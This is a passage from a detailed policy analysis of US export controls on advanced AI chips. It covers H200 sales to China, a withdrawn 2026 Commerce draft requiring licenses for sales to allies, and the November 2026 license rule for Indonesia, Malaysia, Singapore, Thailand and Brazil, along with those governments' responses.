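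| Stage | Chips | Equivalent in 2025 country caps, if all were H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,400,000 | 68 |
| Approved by BIS in the same period | 879,868 | 18 |
| Reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | 12 |
| Reported upper limit on Beijing's approvals | 200,000 | 4 |
| Sold in the quarter to October 25, estimated from revenue | About 89,000 | 2 |

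On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). So far, China's import policy has restricted H200 sales much more than the American volume limit has.

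Chinese companies have turned to weaker chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. The orders have a total list price of over $35 billion.

### The comparison with allies

No allied government appears to have publicly compared its own treatment with China's. By January 2026, the partners that had protested against the country caps had less reason to make that comparison, because most could again buy H200s, and newer chips, without a license.

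If the country caps had still been in force, comparing them with China's limit would have been awkward for Washington. India has about as many people as China, but its cap was one-seventeenth of China's estimated H200 limit. Poland had the same cap as India, which would have allowed it more than twice as many chips per person as China.

Allies could still lose out because, as CNAS points out, the supply condition protects only customers in the United States. Nvidia would not break the condition if it made a Polish or Japanese buyer wait for B200s while it produced H200s for China, as long as American orders were not affected.

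## The 2026 draft that would have required US approval for sales to allies

Six weeks after BIS's rule on sales to China took effect, the Commerce Department sent White House reviewers a draft that would have also required licenses for sales to allies. As reporters described it, a German or Japanese company would have needed US permission for almost any purchase of advanced AI chips, and the largest buyers might have had to invest in American data centers to get that permission. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026, fifteen days after submitting it, and never published the text.

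### What Commerce confirmed

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House unit that reviews regulations before agencies publish them, received the draft on February 26 under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), BIS submitted it as a final rule, which suggests that BIS meant to issue it without another round of public comment. A year earlier, the government's agenda of planned regulations had described the project as "a more streamlined framework" to replace parts of the Diffusion Rule.

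According to BTW Media, OIRA's record lists the draft as "Withdrawn" on March 13 and gives no explanation or publication date. The only other official source is a statement Commerce posted on X on March 5, the day the press reported the plan. Commerce confirmed "ongoing internal government discussions" about formalizing the approach used in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also promised not to return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

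Commerce did not confirm any thresholds or conditions. Those details come from leaks and from people who did not give their names.

### The reported steps

Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) describes a plan to require US permission for "virtually all exports" of AI accelerators. The Diffusion Rule had also required a license for every country, but made an exception for companies from 18 allies. Alper and Nellis of Reuters, who saw a document setting out the plan, report that the new rules would drop the premise that close allies should escape most restrictions.

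*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, summarizes what Bloomberg and other outlets reported about the steps. The table compares that version with Reuters's. The last column assumes that all the chips are Nvidia GB300s.

| Size of purchase | Reuters | Bloomberg | Upper end in 2025 country caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible license; exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer installs software against clustering | Simple review, with a limited exemption | 0.08 |
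| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington | Advance clearance before a license application, with disclosure of the business model and possible site visits | 7.6 |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials | Same as the step below | 15 |
| Above 200,000 | Investment in US data centers or security guarantees | Security commitments by the host government and matching investment in US AI | No upper end |

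The accounts differ most on the top tier. In the Reuters account, a country could have offered either investment or security guarantees, so France might have avoided having to invest by promising strict controls. In the other account, a country would have needed to offer both. The Korea Economic Institute of America (2026), a Washington institute with South Korean funding, mentions only the investment, which it describes as an agreement to build AI data centers in the United States.

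Reuters gives the thresholds as numbers of chips, while Bloomberg gives them as numbers of GB300s or their equivalent. A plain chip count would have allowed more computing power with each new generation, as would the reported chip figure for the Emirates. If BIS had counted GB300 equivalents, a buyer would have reached the top threshold of 200,000 with about 86,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Bloomberg also reported that this threshold applied to chips that one company held in one country, while Reuters refers more loosely to exports and installations.

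The lowest step allowed more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. A thousand GB300s total 60 million TPP, more than twice what a buyer could have received in a year under that exception. But the buyer would have had to accept monitoring and software that kept the chips from joining a larger cluster. US officials had invited similar technical limits in 2023. If the software worked, a smuggler could not have combined the orders of many shell companies into one large training cluster, but could still have used each small installation to run finished models.

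Fudan University also expects checks on small buyers' ownership and funding, and perhaps a requirement that their chips report their location. It infers this from existing BIS guidance and bills in Congress, not from the draft. The document Reuters saw did not cover model weights, which the Diffusion Rule had restricted.

### A threshold per buyer, with a price

Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the 2026 draft, as reported, set no limit on a country's total. Five companies in one country could each have held 150,000 GB300s, for a combined total 57 times the 2025 country cap, without reaching the level at which the investment condition applied. They would have needed licenses and government assurances, but one company's chips would not have counted against another's allowance.

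The draft would have removed the race for licenses that the Semiconductor Industry Association feared in 2025. It would also have given Washington much less control over a country's total computing power, unless officials refused applications in order to limit it. The draft focused on very large clusters under one owner. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, 200,000 GB300s need about 380 megawatts before cooling.

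Companies would have had a reason to stay just below the threshold. Suppose a French company wanted 210,000 GB300s, and Washington asked for American data centers of equal size, as it had asked of the Emirates. The company or its government would have had to finance about 400 megawatts of data centers in the United States, but the company could have avoided the condition by ordering 10,001 fewer chips. If only the chips above the threshold had to be matched, the requirement would have been about 19 megawatts, and the company would probably have ordered all 210,000. It is unclear from the accounts which calculation Commerce had in mind.

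The company could also have split the project with a partner so that each owned 105,000 chips. To prevent this, BIS would have needed a rule for adding up the holdings of related companies, like the one it had for small orders in 2025. Such a rule would still not have covered two unrelated investors who shared a site.

In the same week, officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 Nvidia H200s per Chinese buyer. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports that AMD's comparable MI325 chips would have counted toward the limit. That many H200s have about the same TPP as 20,000 GB300s. A Chinese company could not have bought more than that, while an allied company could have bought ten times as much computing power before the US government asked for investment, and could have kept buying if it met the conditions.

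The draft was also less strict than the Gulf agreements in one respect. G42 and Humain had each received permission for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s after their governments promised to invest in the United States. Under the reported steps, orders of that size would have needed only government assurances, which Saudi Arabia had already given, according to the document Reuters saw.

### How Nscale's data centers would have fared

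Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, the British cloud company that is installing about 200,000 GB300s for Microsoft. The university argues that Washington would have scrutinized every Nscale site in Europe. That is right, but the total makes the project look closer to the investment threshold than it was, because Nscale planned to put about 104,000 of the chips in Texas, where they need no export license. According to its October 2025 announcement, the rest were to go to Norway (52,000), Britain (23,000) and Portugal (12,600).

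Under the Diffusion Rule, Nscale could have bought the chips for Norway and Britain with a certification instead of a license. The 2026 draft would have required licenses for both sites and, according to Reuters, assurances from both governments. According to Bloomberg, Nscale would also have needed advance clearance, and might have had to disclose its arrangement with Microsoft to get it. A delay by the Norwegian or US government could then have left a finished building in Norway without chips.

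The draft would have been better for the Portuguese site in one way, because the order would not have reduced the number of chips other buyers in Portugal could import. Under the Diffusion Rule, the order would have nearly filled the country's cap. Nscale could have avoided the cap by becoming a universal validated end user, but only narrowly, since the Portuguese chips are about 6.6% of the project and the limit for one capped country was 7%. Under the 2026 draft, the order would have needed the same permission as one in Norway.

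Portugal and Poland had objected to being placed in a lower tier than France and Germany. The draft would have removed that distinction by requiring US licenses for sales to all four countries.

Nscale's European sites total fewer than 88,000 chips, so they would not have required investment in the United States even if BIS had counted them together. The EU's planned gigafactories, with more than 100,000 chips each, would have exceeded the size at which Reuters mentions visits by American officials, but would have stayed below the investment threshold unless they doubled in size. In its 2025 trade deal, the EU had already promised to prevent diversion, but it is unclear whether Washington would have accepted that promise as an assurance from all 27 members or demanded one from each host government.

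### Reactions in industry and among allies

Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) quotes an industry source calling the plan "diffusion 2.0". Nvidia and AMD did not immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment. Nvidia's shares fell 1.7% and AMD's fell 2% on March 5, though declines this small could be partly due to other news.

In one of the few on-the-record assessments, Saif Khan, a former security official in the Biden administration now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the rule could reduce diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he considered the license requirements "overly broad" and saw a risk that the administration would use them to bargain with allies. The requirements for low-risk countries are the hardest to defend on security grounds. If BIS had no particular concern about a data center in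 Norway, making its owner or the Norwegian government finance another in Texas would not make the Norwegian one safer.

Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, thought the effect on Nvidia and AMD would depend on how quickly BIS issued licenses and what conditions it attached. Speed was a concern because the Semiconductor Industry Association had doubted BIS's capacity even under the Diffusion Rule, under which allied companies would have needed no license.

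Allied governments had only eight days between the first reports and the withdrawal, and none appears to have protested publicly as Poland did in 2025. They may have objected in private or waited for a published text. The idea stayed in discussion among allies. In July 2026, a paper from the Korea Economic Institute of America cited the draft to show why access to computing power had become an important policy question. Although South Korea had been an exempt ally under the Diffusion Rule, the paper proposes quotas on computing power and security checks that get stricter as the risk increases, rather than unlimited access.

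### Why Commerce withdrew it

Commerce has not given a reason for the withdrawal. Freifeld (2026), in Reuters' first report on it, found none in the official posting, and a Commerce spokesperson did not immediately respond. An unnamed US official later told Freifeld that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft" and that all the reported discussions had been preliminary.

The most likely explanation for the withdrawal is disagreement inside the administration. A week earlier, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" or the administration's wish to promote American AI exports. After the withdrawal, a former official, also unnamed, told Freifeld that it probably reflected differing views on how to combine AI leadership with national security.

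Another administration official described the draft to Axios as a "very, very early set of ideas", which is hard to reconcile with its submission to OIRA as a final rule. Axios' source also said that the draft was 129 pages long, that it was BIS's sixth version and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to sign it before it could leave the department. The source expected the review's results by March 12. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13. It may have failed the review, or Commerce may have taken it back to revise it.

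Axios thought Trump would still want some control over other countries' access because he saw chip exports as a bargaining tool. The withdrawal left him little leverage over most allies, since their companies could still buy chips without a license. The White House official may therefore have objected more to a general rule resembling Biden's than to using chips as leverage.

Three days later, Commerce invited American companies to propose export packages that combine chips, data storage, AI models and security. Kim (2026), in *US to Seek ‘Full-Stack’ AI Export Package Proposals From April 1*, reports that approved groups could get easier access to federal credit and priority in license reviews. The program came from a July 2025 executive order, so Commerce did not create it to replace the draft. Priority in license reviews would help companies selling to Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, but it would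 help little with sales to Germany or Japan, which needed no license once the draft was dropped.

Chemical Facility Security News expected BIS to submit a revised version "sooner rather than later". When BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule in November, it left most allies without a license requirement. Morrison Foerster reports that the replacement added a requirement for five named countries but excluded American companies from it.

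## The November 2026 license requirement for five countries

Eight months after Commerce withdrew its draft, BIS issued a much narrower rule. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The rule also restricts exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau, in practice mainly Chinese companies.

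BIS made this an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication but can still change. The public has until January 19, 2027, to comment. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", but it covers the same control list entries, 3A090 and 4A090.

### Who needs a license

The exception for small orders is gone, so a Malaysian company now needs a license for even one H100, and a university in Kuala Lumpur that wants 100 has to apply too. An American cloud company in the same city can install 100,000 H100s without a license if the exporter files the required reports.

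The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not give a review policy for applications from the five countries in its summary of the rule. At the same time, it restored its 2023 license requirement for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumed approval for those countries unless the buyer or its ultimate parent came from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. If BIS treats the five countries the same way, an honest Malaysian buyer can expect to get a license, though not by any particular date.

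Most of the countries that faced a cap in 2025, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India, need no license. The United Arab Emirates has not needed one since July 2026. Chinese-owned companies in any of these countries still need a license.

| Buyer of H100s | Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | Country cap of 50,000, plus small orders | No license |
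| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Country cap of 50,000, plus small orders | License for any number; no national total |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | Up to 7% of its computing power, if validated | No license; exporter reports the sale |
| German cloud company in Malaysia | Up to 7% of its computing power, if validated | License for any number |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Country cap of 50,000, plus small orders | License for any number; no national total |
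| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The rule also affects chip designers in the five countries. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless there is an accepted way to show that they are not. BIS reduced the number of ways open to designers in countries that need a license. A start-up in Singapore could therefore have more trouble getting its own processor made, even one not meant for AI.

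### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

As late as 2014, BIS confirmed that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new control still regulates shipments of chips, but whether a shipment needs a license now depends partly on who will use the chips over the internet. An exporter needs one if it has "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to customers from arms-embargoed countries or Macau:

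12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

The same threshold equals 200 of Nvidia's GB300s or 85 of its Rubin chips, about 1.5% of a 2025 country cap. At 40% of their theoretical peak, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese customer cannot train a leading model on the chips it may rent without a license at one site. ByteDance, however, expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, which would power over 600 times as many H100s as the threshold allows.

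An operator cannot avoid the control by dividing a customer's work among connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 at a linked site in Singapore, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the control applies. Ten unconnected sites could each rent the company 700 H100s without reaching the threshold, but the company could not easily train one large model on those 7,000 chips without fast links between the sites.

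BIS is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. It refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". If the threshold applies to the combined total for all such customers, ten companies renting 100 H100s each would exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to address both the threshold and the counting method in comments to BIS.

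The control also applies when a data center changes its business after buying the chips. A Thai operator that bought 5,000 H100s for local hospitals would need a license before renting 1,000 of them to Alibaba.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Operators must have the license by then, so a slow decision by BIS could hurt one that applied in good time. The deadline is also 29 days after comments close, which leaves BIS little time to correct the rule first.

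An operator could argue that it needs no license to keep renting out chips it bought legally. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". But an operator that won this argument might still lose access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, which is probably the more serious threat to its business.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show a user. ByteDance could rent any number of chips to run TikTok's recommendations, but would come under the control if it used them to train a language model. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so the operator would have to know who owned its customer and what the customer was using the chips for.

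American buyers are exempt only from the license requirement for the five countries. Microsoft can install chips in Johor without a license, but it would need one to rent Tencent more than 12,000,000 TPP there. The rental control applies to exports to overseas data centers, so it does not appear to stop Tencent from renting the same chips inside the United States.

BIS reviews applications under the data-center control case by case, but it still applies a presumption of denial to Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of using H100s in Malaysia if a Malaysian company owns them.

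### Megaspeed and the evidence of diversion

BIS chose the five countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in them. Its summary of the rule gives no evidence of that risk for any of the five, but investigators in Singapore and Malaysia had been active in the preceding weeks.

*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the best-known case. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across Southeast Asia. Authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating whether Megaspeed and other companies broke either country's laws. Garekar reports no finding against Megaspeed.

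Megaspeed's legal position depends on what it did with the chips and who owned it. If it sent controlled chips to China without a license, it broke US export rules. If it had a Chinese parent, it needed a license even for chips that stayed in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates that requirement to November 17, 2023. But if Megaspeed was independent and only rented computing power to Chinese customers, it did what BIS had long treated as outside its rules. That last case would justify the data-center control but would not be evidence of diversion.

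The case became a political scandal on November 8, after the disclosure of an affair between [chipmaker]'s chief executive, [executive A], and [executive B], a former top executive of [company]. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, an allegation that he disputes. He resigned on November 12, and [chipmaker] reinstated him on November 23. At a Senate hearing on December 3, he said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with [chipmaker] chips, according to [news outlet]. [Publication] reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or [chipmaker].

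The evidence of smuggling from Malaysia is firmer. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that customs officers seized AI chips worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million) in October and suspected a syndicate of smuggling chips through the country's main airport. At $25,000 each, that is about 490 H100s, or 1% of the 2025 country cap, so a cap would hardly have affected smuggling on this scale.

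Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in purchases of servers, including some from the American supplier Super Micro. Its Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests. The best-known cases that autumn concerned Singapore and Malaysia, so they do less to explain why BIS also chose Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

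Domestic politics may have influenced the timing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule as President Trump left for Asia, three days before he was due to meet President Xi Jinping. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export control and suggests that the White House did not leave the matter to Commerce.

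### Singapore's response

Singapore's digital development ministry and its energy and trade ministry responded within hours. Their joint statement, which AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) also covers, did not criticize the rule. The ministries said they were studying the details, asking affected companies about the likely impact and talking to US authorities about how the rule would work.

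*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes Singapore's government as saying that it does "not condone" companies that use their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. The government promises action against companies that "flout our laws", meaning Singapore's, so the statement is compatible with its 2025 position that it need not enforce another country's unilateral export controls.

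The ministries' most specific aim was to explore "trusted access for Singapore companies". They did not explain the phrase, but it suggests some form of advance approval or easier licensing for local buyers. Garekar expects the rule to divide Singapore's market, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips without a license and local data-center companies cannot. Singapore had planned to help its companies apply for national validated end user status. That status no longer exists, so Singapore would have to negotiate a replacement.

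Data-center operators in Singapore will also have to check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. A customer registered in Singapore may be a shell company for a Chinese parent, and the operator's license could depend on detecting this.

### Malaysia and the other three countries

Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes investors and lenders reassessing their risks, especially in projects that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies.

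On November 13, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centers were on hold, according to banking executives. BIS had not yet issued the rule, so the banks were reacting to the smuggling investigations and the prospect of new controls. A license requirement with no deadline for decisions is unlikely to reassure them.

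The Malaysian government accepted that its companies would have to follow the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18, a minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for clarification. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once the US government officially communicated its requirements. The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would work with customs to review past shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for more guidance and support for companies that now need licenses.

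Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line in parliament on December 1, but he spoke mostly about exports of chips made in Malaysia. He said Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. He refused to accept the same condition for Chinese or other foreign companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The license requirement concerns advanced chips that enter Malaysia, so his remarks do not show whether Malaysia accepts it. He did say he had concerns about the data center restrictions and had raised Malaysia's position with Trump in Manila.

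On December 6, Anwar called the matter "quite worrying" but under control for now. Two of his ministers were to assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil do not appear to have published responses as detailed as Singapore's. All five governments have reason to be careful in public, because BIS is watching for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. BIS lists import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system among the possible consequences.

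### A list of countries instead of a cap

The new rule sets no national cap. BIS could license 200,000 H100s for Malaysia in a year, four times the 2025 cap, or very few. Malaysian companies no longer have to compete for a share of a fixed quota, but they also cannot show a bank a published figure for how many chips the country may import.

For Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, the rule meets the main objections of 2025. Their companies can buy any number of chips without a license, and the three countries no longer rank below Germany or France. This could change, because the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

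The objection about status is now stronger for the five countries on the list. In 2025 Singapore shared its status with about 150 other countries, but in November 2026 it was one of five that BIS had singled out for an "unacceptable risk of diversion". BIS gave a reason this time, whereas it never told Poland why it had a cap. A government that knows the reason can try to address it by prosecuting smugglers or checking re-exports, as Malaysia has begun to do. However, BIS has not said how much a country must improve to get off the list.

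The objection about fair competition has also become stronger. American cloud companies no longer face the 7% limit in Malaysia, while their Malaysian competitors need a license for every purchase. In 2025, a cloud company from a close ally such as Germany or Japan could have had the same validated status as Microsoft, but it now needs a license in the five countries and Microsoft does not.

Licensing lets officials reject suspicious buyers, but they may still approve one that later ships the chips out of the country. To guard against this, BIS could make individual licenses conditional on the chip counts and location checks it had planned for validated companies.

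Smugglers could also move to countries not on the list, as the Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2025. BIS can respond by adding those countries, but each addition would also restrict honest buyers there. Some of the partners that escaped the caps could then need licenses.

The data-center control covers remote access, which the cap hardly limited. The customers' nationality now matters wherever the data center is, including in Poland or France, because the control does not depend on a list of host countries.

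Under the 2025 rule, a Brazilian data-center company that wanted 60,000 H100s would have needed validated status or a doubled national cap. It can now apply for all 60,000 at once, without waiting for its government to negotiate a higher cap or competing with other Brazilian buyers for a share of a quota. But it cannot qualify for advance approval by improving its security, and an American competitor could order the same chips for a site in São Paulo without applying for a license.
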